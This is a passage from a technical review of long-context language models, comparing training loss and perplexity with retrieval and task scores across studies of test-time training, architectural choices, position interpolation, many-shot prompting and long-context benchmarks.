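The test-time training model of Tandon and colleagues is the clearest example of lower loss without better retrieval. It had lower loss than a full-attention model but rarely found a passkey far back in the context. Both models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same data with the same budget, so differences in size or data cannot explain the result.

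For anything older than the last 8,000 tokens, which its sliding window covers, the design relies on changes to its own weights. It reads the input in batches of 1,000 tokens, predicts each token from the ones before it, and then adjusts some of its weights to make those predictions better:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η · (average gradient of the loss over batch i)

W_i is the adjustable weights after batch *i*, and η is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. An input of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. These updates affect only the last quarter of the model's blocks, and they change one layer in each. A second layer in each of those blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned before.

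An ordinary model gains little from such updates because it wasn't trained for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore run the updates on each training sequence, measure the resulting loss, and adjust the starting weights to lower it. They first tried this on a toy Transformer without attention, which uses only the token immediately before the one it predicts. Trained this way, the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention over 128 tokens, whereas the updates barely helped when training hadn't included them.

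The updates carry useful information across long distances. In a 24-layer model, updating six layers was enough for loss to improve with context length as it did under full attention, but updating only one or three was not. However, the gradient is an average over a thousand tokens, and a passkey occupies only a few of them. Recurring names, topics and style push the weights in a consistent direction from batch to batch, while a random string that appears once probably changes them very little.

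Most of the advantage in loss comes from the earlier tokens and has a different cause. It already appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so at that point it cannot come from compressed text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention is at a disadvantage because a single set of weights must predict well at every position in the window. Their own model's starting weights need to suit only the first batch, because later updates will adapt them. Kaplan and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2020 for why models with tiny windows did best on the earliest tokens.

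The passkey scores are the share of trials in which the model found the passkey. The scores at shorter lengths show where recall stops.

| | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of input inside an 8K window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Test-time training | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Sliding window only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
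| Five sliding-window layers to one full | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

At the shorter lengths too, the test-time training model's score follows the share of the input inside its window almost exactly. Within the window, its recall is good. On a harder test, recalling a long random identifier, it scored 0.77 at 8,000 tokens, against 0.64 for full attention. At 128,000 tokens it scored 0.03, while full attention still scored 0.64.

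A model that compresses its input may do better on other tasks. Summarizing a novel or answering a question about its plot depends more on repeated information, which the updates may preserve.

A smaller mismatch between loss and retrieval appears among models that all use full attention when tested. Peng, Ghosh and Quesnelle (2026), in *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention*, trained models of 530 million parameters on sequences of about 98,000 tokens. For the first 10,000 steps, most layers attended only to selected tokens and to summaries of groups of tokens, and then they switched to full attention for the last 6,000. All four versions tested for retrieval ended with lower training loss than a model that had used full attention throughout. However, one of the four retrieved a hidden digit in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 72 per cent for the full-attention model, despite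 its lower loss (0.695 compared with 0.724).

In one pair, the version that selected fewer tokens had lower loss (0.688 against 0.697) but slightly worse retrieval (73 per cent against 76, where random guessing would score 10). Each model had 420 trials, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. The seven-point difference is less likely to be chance, but it also comes from one training run per version. These models were too weak for an ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test.

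### Twenty-six similar models

The models in OlmPool, a collection from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are much more alike. *Cracks in the Foundation* describes 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each trained on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer, and then on a further 10 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000. The models differ mainly in four architectural choices, each of which appears in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families.

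One choice is *QK normalisation*. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token to decide how much weight that earlier token gets. QK normalisation rescales both vectors before the comparison, which makes training more stable but limits how much more weight one token can get than the others. Another choice, *grouped-query attention*, saves memory by using one set of keys for several queries. The other two are sliding-window attention in three layers out of four, and initial training on windows of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

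After extension, HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and RULER scores ranged from 44.7 to 67.7. The standard measurements did little to predict these differences. The table shows the share of the variation in HELMET scores that each quantity accounts for (R²).

| Measurement | R² with HELMET at 32K |
|---|---|
| Training loss at the end of initial training | 0.29 |
| Training loss at the end of extension | 0.06 |
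| Perplexity on WikiText, the best of 11 text samples | 0.39 |
| Perplexity on academic text and code | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Average of 16 short-context benchmarks | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8K, before extension | 0.32 |
| Number of the four choices present | 0.67 |

Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, says that standard training signals give almost no indication of long-context performance. That is slightly too strong for the best of these figures, but none of them would let a developer predict a 20-point drop. The correlations are weak partly because the models in the study have the same data and nearly the same size, so their losses fall within a narrow range. A collection that included badly trained models would probably show a stronger correlation, as Lu's did.

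By contrast, LongPPL, which scores only the tokens that depend on distant text, correlated closely with HELMET and RULER scores across the collection. In versions of the Llama design with 4, 8, 16 and 32 sets of keys, scores on both benchmarks rose with the number of sets while LongPPL fell. The researchers measured LongPPL after extension, which gave it an advantage over loss measured at the end of initial training. But timing cannot explain the whole difference, because ordinary loss at the end of extension predicted HELMET scores even less well than the earlier loss did. The choice of which tokens to score therefore mattered more than the use of loss as a measure.

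Most of the four choices have little effect alone. Sliding windows or a shorter initial training window lower the HELMET score by one or two points on average. Normalisation has the largest individual effect. Removing QK normalisation from the Olmo 3 design, and moving another normalisation step to its more usual place, raised the score by 6 points. The reverse change to the Llama 3 design lowered it by 3.8 points. Combining choices can lower the score by far more than their individual effects added together. Sliding windows lowered it by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by about 9 points, on average, in models with it. This is why counting the choices predicts the scores better than any measure of loss.

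More training did not close the gap. The worst design still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of context extension than the Llama design did after 1 billion. The gap also remained when the researchers lengthened initial training to as much as 2 trillion tokens for two designs.

The researchers also looked for a cause in the models' attention patterns on 100 long documents. Many models put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens of the input, whatever those tokens contain. These tokens are called an *attention sink*. The weights of each head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, must add up to one, so the head can put weight on the sink when nothing else is relevant. Other researchers have treated sinks as a defect, partly because they make models harder to compress. In OlmPool, models that put a larger share of their attention on the first 100 tokens tended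 to score better on HELMET (R² = 0.38).

This does not show that sinks cause better performance. The models cluster by whether they use QK normalisation, which weakens sinks and lowers scores, so strong sinks may only indicate that a model lacks it. The evidence on how evenly attention spreads is less clear, because the paper's heading and text contradict each other on whether QK normalisation makes attention more or less even. Models with QK normalisation put less attention on a needle after reading the input, but across the whole collection of models, attention to the needle correlated at most slightly with task scores.

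### An extension that lowered perplexity but failed at arithmetic

Average loss can also give a false impression of what a single model gains from extension. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, tested this with position interpolation, one of the exact methods in Lu's comparison. Llama models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors, with each pair turning at its own speed θ. For two tokens *r* positions apart, a pair's contribution to the attention score depends on cos(θr) and sin(θr). To extend the window by a factor α, position interpolation slows every rotation by that factor:

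cos((θ/α) · r) = cos(θ · (r/α))

With α = 4, the method encodes tokens 4,000 positions apart as if they were 1,000 apart, a distance that occurred in training. It also encodes tokens one position apart as if they were a quarter of a position apart. The method therefore widens the range each rotation can cover, but shrinks small differences in position by the same factor, making them harder to distinguish.

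Wu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, which has a 4,096-token context window, long sequences of unrelated arithmetic problems with one- to five-digit numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if the model assigned the highest probability to the right token at every position in the answer. They also measured perplexity over different parts of the sequence.

| Window | Tokens 0–2,048 | 2,048–4,096 | 4,096–8,192 | 8,192–16,384 |
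|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (original) | 2.09 | 2.05 | over 100 | over 100 |
| 8,192 (extended) | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | – |
| 16,384 (extended) | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

Beyond 4,096 tokens, extension lowered perplexity from over 100 to 4.39 or 15.38, but accuracy dropped across the whole range, including the lengths that the original model handled well. Even 4.39 is more than twice the original model's perplexity inside its own window. With the longest window, the extended model's perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16. Guessing evenly among the ten digits would give a perplexity of 10, so the model predicted the answers worse than blind guessing.

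The same method, position interpolation, does little harm to perplexity on ordinary text. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, the first LLaMA model had a perplexity of 7.20 in its original window and 6.83 on the far half of a window of 16,384 tokens. To explain the contrast with arithmetic, Wu and colleagues argue that interpolation should work if the distances between related tokens grow with the input, which they say is roughly true of language. Their evidence is indirect, since they varied how finely they split text into tokens, not the length of the documents. In arithmetic, a longer sequence contains more problems, but the digits of each problem stay just as close together.

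The researchers illustrate this with a small network trained to find a label in a list of eight pairs, where the right pair was always just past the middle. On lists of 16 pairs, the network still attended the same fixed distance back. When the researchers halved the rotation speeds, it attended near the middle instead. Which behaviour is correct depends on the task, so low perplexity on one kind of text doesn't show which is correct for another.

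The arithmetic test measures whether the model can still line up nearby digits when they are deep inside a long input. It does not measure long-range reasoning, because no problem depends on text thousands of tokens back. A loss of precision with digits may not show in text that only has to be roughly right.

### When the needle test saturates first

Loss can also reveal what a task score misses. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as training on 200 billion tokens extended its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model has 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token. Its needle score was close to the maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100 per cent beyond 50 billion, so a developer who relied on that score would have stopped training by then.

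Liang and colleagues used three other measurements. In the most direct one, they took versions of the model from different points in training, lightly instruction-tuned each one, and tested it on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Scores on RULER's question-answering tasks rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion training tokens. Scores on two other benchmarks, MRCR and LongBio, improved only slowly after 50 billion.

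Fine-tuning every version takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also adapted the needle test to measure loss. They give the model the long text, the question and the correct answer, then measure its perplexity on the answer tokens alone. Perplexity can keep improving after the model gets every answer right. It fell until about 150 billion tokens of training.

For the third measurement, they looked for *retrieval heads*, which are attention heads that attend to the needle while the model copies it. Both the number of these heads and their retrieval strength increased with training. The table gives the correlation of each measure with scores after fine-tuning.

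| Measure | RULER | MRCR | LongBio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle score | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity on needle answers | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.63 | −0.82 |
| Number of retrieval heads | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Average retrieval score of heads | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Perplexity on the answer predicted scores best on all three benchmarks, though only by a small margin. All the figures come from successive versions of one model, and any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will correlate. The later fall in perplexity brought no further gain on RULER, where scores had peaked 50 billion tokens earlier. Some of that fall may have come from the model's growing confidence in answers that were already right, an effect Veličković and colleagues warn about. The needle answers also repeat much of the question, so the average perplexity includes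 words the model could predict without finding the needle.

Retrieval heads were less useful for comparing designs. In OlmPool, they differed little between strong and weak models, and their scores were very low in all of them. The researchers think the models may have been too weak for the method to identify these heads reliably. An internal measure that tracks one model's progress may therefore not help in choosing between architectures.

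Liang's results are consistent with the failures of loss described above. Liang's preferred measure scores only the answer to a question about distant text, much as LongPPL scores only tokens that depend on distant text. Ordinary perplexity on texts of 64,000 tokens also fell steadily in Liang's run, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tokens. Because the architecture, tokenizer and training mixture stayed constant, few changes could lower the average loss without improving the use of long text.

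### Conditions for using loss as a guide

The table arranges the comparisons by what each one kept constant.

| Study | Kept constant | Varied | Link between loss and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Test texts | Model, training and extension | None visible in three models |
| Lu and colleagues | Starting model, extension data | Extension method | Strong over ten variants, weak among the best five |
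| Tandon and colleagues | Size, data, training budget | Architecture | Reversed on distant needles |
| Peng and colleagues | Final architecture, data | Attention early in training | Mixed, with small differences |
| *Cracks in the Foundation* | Data, tokenizer, extension recipe | Four architectural choices | Weak for ordinary loss, close for LongPPL |
| Liang and colleagues | Model and recipe | Amount of training | Strong for loss on answers |

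Loss is most useful for following one model through one training run. It is next most useful for comparing full-attention models that share a tokenizer, test text and scoring method. In those comparisons, a large gap in loss usually means that a context extension has failed. A small gap means little, because a difference of a few hundredths of a nat can come from either better use of distant text or slightly better prediction of everything else. Key tokens are so rare that even a large improvement on all of them may lower the average loss by only that much, and the five best variants in Lu's study were within 0.027 nats of one another.

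When architectures differ, even a large gap in loss can mislead, as Landmark's needle score showed. Loss must then be measured on tokens that depend on distant text, at the length the application needs. LongPPL does this for ordinary documents, and perplexity on the answers does it for a known question. If the task requires exact recall or precise positions, neither can replace a test of the task itself, because a model may give the right answer a fairly high probability and still prefer a wrong one. The final comparison should also come after instruction fine-tuning, since Gao's best data mixtures before and after that stage differed.

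Architecture is the hardest case in practice, because developers must choose it long before they extend the context window. In the OlmPool experiments, the researchers stopped one long training run after 70 billion tokens, extended the model for 10 billion more, and already obtained meaningful long-context scores. The gap between the two designs they followed stayed much the same from 140 billion tokens to 2 trillion. A trial extension early in training can therefore reveal a weak design that the loss curve would not show, and it takes less compute than finishing the whole process.

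## What happens when more examples are added to the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Long context windows leave room for hundreds or thousands of these *in-context examples*. Adding more of them allows an unusually clean comparison of loss with task performance, because the model and the test questions stay the same while the prompt grows.

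### Building a prompt from hundreds of examples

In a classification task, each example is an input followed by its label, such as a bank customer's message followed by "lost or stolen card". In mathematics, an example is usually a problem, a worked solution and a final answer. All the examples follow the same template, and the prompt ends with a new question in that template, with the answer left for the model to complete. Researchers call this *many-shot* prompting when the prompt contains hundreds of examples.

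Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, studied the effect of adding examples by shuffling a training set ten times, taking the first *n* examples from each shuffle and averaging the results. Within each shuffle, a longer prompt therefore contained the shorter one plus new examples. Their classification examples averaged 21 to 27 tokens, so a thousand of them take up less than 30,000 tokens. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), however, note in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that a geometry problem with its worked solution can be about thirty times as long as a banking example. At that length, 128 of them would fill roughly 100,000 tokens.

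Loss and accuracy measure different things on such a prompt. To measure loss, a researcher places a reference solution after the final question and records the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the correct tokens before it. To measure accuracy, the researcher lets the model write its own solution and checks only the final answer. A mistake in the second step of the model's own solution carries over into the third, whereas in the loss measurement the third step always follows a correct second step.

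### Falling loss and falling accuracy on MATH

*AdapShot* (2026) describes *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) as the pioneering systematic study of such prompts. The study used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a very long context window, and found that hundreds of examples gave better results than the usual handful in both classification and generation tasks. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, accuracy fell once the prompt contained more than about 125 examples, but loss kept improving.

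A single model produced both MATH curves, so differences in architecture, tokenizer or training data cannot explain the result. The model's predictions continued to improve, so it was still benefiting from the added text. The result does not show why accuracy fell.

One possible reason is that worked solutions contain many tokens that follow from style and notation. Suppose a reference solution has 200 tokens, ten of which decide the answer. Suppose also that extra examples lower the loss by 0.05 nats on each of the other 190 tokens, because they show how such solutions are usually phrased, but raise it by 0.1 nats on each of the ten. The average loss per token then falls by 0.0425 nats, even though the probability of getting all ten decisive tokens right falls by 63 per cent.

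Agarwal and colleagues also compared human-written solutions with model-written ones. The human-written solutions gave lower loss but often worse performance. The mismatch between loss and performance therefore also appears when the source of the solutions changes, so prompt length alone cannot explain it. Selecting the examples with the lowest loss can also mean selecting ones that lead to worse performance. If the reference solutions are human-written too, human-written examples have an advantage in loss because they share the same conventions.

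*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) still relied on loss for most design decisions, arguing that it gives a smooth signal, depends less on formatting than benchmark scores do, and agrees well with downstream ability. These reasons do not show that the number of examples with the lowest loss is the best number for a prompt.

### Learning the task or consulting similar examples

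Results are better for classification. Bertsch and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on five datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. For a version of Llama 2 with its context extended to 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by up to 50.8. Accuracy sometimes levelled off as examples were added, but it did not drop significantly. Each answer is a label of a few words, so the model has little room to improve at predicting the surrounding text while getting worse at the answer.

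Extra examples might help because the model combines them into a better general rule for the task, or because a larger set is more likely to contain something close to the new question. Bertsch and colleagues separated these explanations by restricting attention between examples. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. This removed nearly all direct connections between distant examples, but the final question could still attend to every example.

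On Banking-77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 labels, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95 per cent of the accuracy of full attention. Accuracy was near zero with blocks of fewer than ten, so examples need some others around them to be useful. When blocks had more than about ten examples, adding more blocks of the same size raised accuracy sharply, even though each example still had the same amount of context. The researchers concluded that the gains come mainly from having more relevant examples to retrieve.

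Another comparison supports this. On Banking-77, choosing a single example that shared words with the question gave accuracy 51.5 points higher than choosing one at random. With 1,500 examples, the advantage was only 4.9 points, presumably because a random set that large already contains messages similar to the question.

The attention test does not completely rule out learning across examples. Information can still pass between blocks through the model's layers, and the model can combine evidence from many examples when it processes the final question. Which examples appear next to each other also matters more than simple lookup would suggest. Grouping examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a prompt of 1,169 examples.

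Larger models had less to gain from more examples. On the dataset with 151 labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved at first, but their accuracy levelled off early. Part of their improvement came from learning which labels were allowed, because this test, unlike the others, didn't restrict what the models could write.

### Worked solutions

Chung and colleagues found that consulting similar examples does not explain how adding examples affects performance on reasoning tasks. They ranked training questions by similarity to the test question and built prompts from either the most similar or the least similar ones. Similar questions helped on Banking-77 but gave worse results than dissimilar ones on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. Two geometry problems may look alike but need different methods, so a similar example may show the model the wrong method.

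Chung and colleagues found that adding worked solutions to the prompt made accuracy unstable, and often lowered it, in models that do not write out extended reasoning before answering, including Llama 3.3 70B. Agarwal and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on MATH. Chung and colleagues report accuracy, not loss. The models they tested also did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's solutions, even when some of their own reached a wrong answer. This advantage was smaller in stronger models.

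Chung and colleagues report that models trained for extended reasoning do benefit from more examples. Their figures for prompts in the original order show a less regular pattern:

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
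| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Detective stories | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Detective stories | Qwen3-14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |

Only one row rises at every step. Qwen3-14B does not improve on geometry until the last doubling, and it gets worse on detective stories. The order of the examples may explain some of this irregularity. In classification, order matters less as examples are added, but in these reasoning tasks the spread in scores between random orders grew. Reordering the same 64 examples so that each led smoothly to the next raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points.

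Chung and colleagues tested whether the models follow the worked steps by replacing every solution in the geometry examples with the solution to the first problem, while keeping the questions and answers the same. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered accuracy from 67.0 to 65.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1 to 70.6 per cent for Qwen3-14B. They take the drop as evidence that the models absorb procedures from the examples. However, even with mismatched solutions, going from 16 to 128 examples produced 87 per cent of the usual gain in the smaller model and about half of it in the larger one. Much of the benefit therefore came from something other than matching steps, such as the questions, the answers or the format.

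### Where the gains level off

The number of useful examples varies from about four to several thousand. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of tasks, using two Llama models. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) is about detecting illicit promotion online, using either two labels or several. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models see random walks through a graph and must predict the node two steps to the right.

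| Task | Effect of more examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two labels | Levels off at 16 to 32 | *Seeing the Unseen* |
| Choice among several labels | No clear plateau by 128 | *Seeing the Unseen* |
| Banking messages, 77 labels | Levels off at 3,850 to 5,390 | Upasani and colleagues |
| School mathematics and science questions | Sharp gain from a few, then flat | Upasani and colleagues |
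| Graduate science questions, with written reasoning | Improves up to 4, then flattens and falls | Upasani and colleagues |
| Translation | Small but consistent gains | Upasani and colleagues |
| Graph tracking | Gains shrink gradually up to 32 | *Few-Shot Demonstrations* |

Examples seem to help as long as they supply information the model doesn't already have. Showing each of 77 labels once takes at least 77 examples, and showing the boundaries between them takes many more. A model that can already translate needs little more than to be shown the languages and the format. Upasani and colleagues give a similar explanation, and suggest that long reasoning examples also compete for the model's attention.

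The plateau for banking messages may partly reflect the limit of the model's context window, and not only the point at which the examples stop being informative. At the average length that Bertsch and colleagues measured, 3,850 to 5,390 examples come to about 105,000 to 148,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in this test, has a window of about 128,000 tokens.

The effect of adding examples depends on how many of them the task requires the model to use, as well as on the task's number of labels. *AdapShot* cites work from 2025 that separates tasks where a few similar examples are enough from tasks where the model must take in all of them. Models handled 64,000 tokens of examples on the first kind of task, but some got worse at 16,000 on the second.

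In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), two ways of lengthening a prompt raised accuracy at first, but as the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell below that of the original prompt, which contained no examples. The paper concludes that length alone is enough to cause this drop, and that this is a separate problem from choosing unhelpful examples.

### A scaling law for task scores

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* tries to capture such curves in a formula that predicts task scores directly, without using loss. The predicted score P is a product of three terms:

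P = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

*C* is the compute used in training, and *n* is the length of the prompt in tokens. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each task. Each bracket starts near zero and rises towards 1, so each further increase in compute or prompt length helps less. Because the brackets are multiplied together, a long prompt cannot make up for a weak model. The penalty lowers the score when the prompt exceeds the model's context limit.

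Montgomery and colleagues fitted the formula to 12 versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context limits from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The prompts contained up to 511 solved examples of the same kind of task as the question. The scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and, for the third, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | A | C₀ | α | B | n₀ | β | Mean absolute error |
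|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9.96 | 9.7 × 10²⁹ | 0.26 | 62.24 | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 0.56 | 0.010 |
| Common sense | 99.39 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 0.40 | 96.31 | 3.5 × 10³ | 1.12 | 0.037 |
| Translation | 5.55 | 5.4 × 10²⁹ | 0.23 | 31.82 | 3.0 × 10² | 2.97 | 0.007 |

For the original Llama 2 7B, C is 7.77 × 10²². The compute bracket is then 0.133 for arithmetic, so the formula predicts at most 13.3 per cent accuracy, however many examples the prompt contains. With a prompt of 200 tokens, the second bracket is 0.809. With 400 tokens it is 0.913. Multiplying by 0.133 gives predicted accuracies of 10.7 and 12.1 per cent. The same calculation for common sense uses a compute bracket of 0.534 and gives these results:

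| Doubling of the prompt | Arithmetic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 tokens | 10.7% to 12.1% (+1.4 points) | 52.3% to 53.4% (+1.1 points) |
| 1,000 to 2,000 tokens | 13.0% to 13.2% (+0.2 points) | 53.4% to 53.4% (no gain) |

The fitted task scores barely improve after 2,000 tokens, whereas the loss that Xiong and colleagues measured kept falling up to 32,768. The formula's average error is 1.0 point for arithmetic and 3.7 points for common sense, so it describes the overall shape of the curve better than it predicts the gain from any one doubling.

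The penalty as printed in the paper has a sign error. It is given as σ(n − L), where n is the prompt length, L is the context limit and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is close to 0 when the prompt is well within the limit and close to 1 when it is well beyond, the reverse of the behaviour the paper describes. The term should be σ(L − n). With lengths in tokens, it then drops from 0.99 to 0.01 over about nine tokens, so it is almost a step function. Fitting without a penalty raises the average error for arithmetic prompts beyond the limit from 0.014 to 0.104.

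The formula also extrapolates well to longer prompts. When Montgomery and colleagues refitted it without the prompts longer than 10,000 tokens, its errors on those prompts were 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006 for the three tasks. But the curves are nearly flat by that length, so this mostly tests whether scores stay flat. For other models, most errors were below 0.07, but the formula underestimated Gemma 2 2B's score on common sense by 0.26.

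Within the context limit, the formula's predicted score can only rise or level off, so it cannot represent the fall that Agarwal and colleagues found on MATH. The arithmetic scores average MATH problems with three other sources, and Llama 2's scores are so low that a similar fall would be hard to see. The fits also depend on the added text being relevant to the question. On RULER, where much of the added text is a distraction, the 7-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token limit scored 0.776 at 4,000 tokens and 0.129 at 128,000.

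## Tasks that gain from long input and tasks that suffer

In a prompt full of solved examples, nearly all the text is relevant to the question. In most long inputs, only part of the text is relevant, and tasks differ in how the model must use that part. In some tasks, the model must find a single fact that shares wording with the question. In others, it must find a fact by its meaning, combine several facts, or draw a conclusion from the whole text. A task can also be a short problem that comes with a lot of other text.

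### One fact, found by wording or by meaning

The question in a needle test usually repeats words from the hidden sentence. If the text contains "the passkey is 48213" and the question asks for the passkey, a model can find the answer by matching the word "passkey". *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, which includes many tests of this kind, as largely saturated for frontier models.

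NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model can identify the sentence as relevant only by using the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small open-weight models on NoLiMa and on one of RULER's question-answering tasks. In the RULER task, the question and the relevant document usually share words. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

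| Model and task | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Share kept from 4K to 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 13% |

The low NoLiMa scores at 4,000 tokens may partly reflect missing knowledge, since a small model may not know where the opera house is. But the questions need the same knowledge at every length, so missing knowledge cannot explain the decline as inputs grow. It may not even explain all the errors at 4,000 tokens, because a method that adjusts the position encoding to suit the question raised the larger model's score at that length from 36.7 to 56.5 per cent. Shortening the prompt with LLMLingua-2, a tool that removes the less informative words, lowered the score from 36.7 to 29.8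 per cent, presumably because it also removed some of the evidence.

Performance also depends on the other text in the input. In one test, *UNREAL* (2026) kept the passage with the answer in every prompt and added either random passages or passages that a search had ranked as relevant to the question. The relevant-looking passages lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with prompt length. A needle test with random filler therefore underestimates how hard it is to answer questions from a real collection of documents on one subject.

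A model can answer a NoLiMa question correctly by guessing the name, without finding the hidden sentence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the benchmark so that the model must also cite its evidence. One version adds a second hidden sentence that contradicts world knowledge, to test whether the model answers from the input or from its parametric knowledge.

### Several facts and changing states

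*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that needle-in-a-haystack tests limit how complex the evidence can be, and that a sentence unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to retrieve. Its benchmark, NoCha, uses whole novels. Readers of each book wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false, and the model must tell which is which. The evidence for a claim may be spread over several chapters.

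Artificial tasks make it easier to control how many facts a question needs. GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI, fills the prompt with a list of links between nodes named by random strings. Some questions ask for a node's parents, which are the nodes that link to it. Others ask for a breadth-first search to find the nodes a given number of links from a starting node. Finding parents takes one pass through the list, looking for a known string, while a search needs a new pass for each step because the nodes reached in one step are the starting points for the next.

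Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, test a similar demand that they call state tracking. In one task, the input gives the cups where the balls start, followed by a long list of swaps, and the model must work out where the balls end up. Each swap is trivial, and the amount to remember does not grow with the length of the list, but missing a single swap can make the answer wrong. If a model processed each swap correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and any mistake made the answer wrong, it would answer correctly 37 per cent of the time after 1,000 swaps and less than 1 per cent of the time after 5,000.

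Two of the tasks use real code repositories. In the first, the model reads the original files and a series of commits (recorded changes to the code), and must write out a few lines as they read after the last commit. In the second, two consecutive commits that change the same lines appear in reverse order, and the model must identify them.

In a study of 30 models, the strongest open-weight models scored above 90 per cent on plain recall at 128,000 tokens, but at the same length they did about as well as simple guessing strategies, or worse, on state tracking. Scores fell by as much as 80 per cent as input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

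Models were instructed not to solve these tasks with code, although a short program could track the cups perfectly, so the results show what a model can do by reading and reasoning alone. Written reasoning often failed because the model ran out of tokens. One Qwen 3.5 model worked through the swaps one by one and ran out somewhere after the 817th. Doubling the reasoning allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but doubling it again did not. Several models trained for extended reasoning did worse than their base models.

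### Counting over the whole text

Some questions require almost every line of the input. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built one set of such questions in *Oolong* from short texts that belong to a few simple categories. Each item lists many of these texts with a date and a user ID but no category, and the model must work out, for example, which category is most common. Other questions concern particular users or changes over time. Each text is easy to categorize on its own, and the researchers removed texts that two mid-range models both misclassified.

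Most models scored below 50 per cent at 128,000 tokens. To test whether classification errors had accumulated, the researchers gave the models the correct category of every text, so they only had to select the relevant entries and count them. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger on longer inputs, so the main difficulty was selecting and counting.

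Part of the decline with length may come from the scoring. The score for a numerical answer is 0.75 to the power of the absolute error. A model that always miscounts by 1 per cent would therefore score 0.75 on a list of 100 relevant texts, where it is off by one, and 0.06 on a list of 1,000, where it is off by ten.

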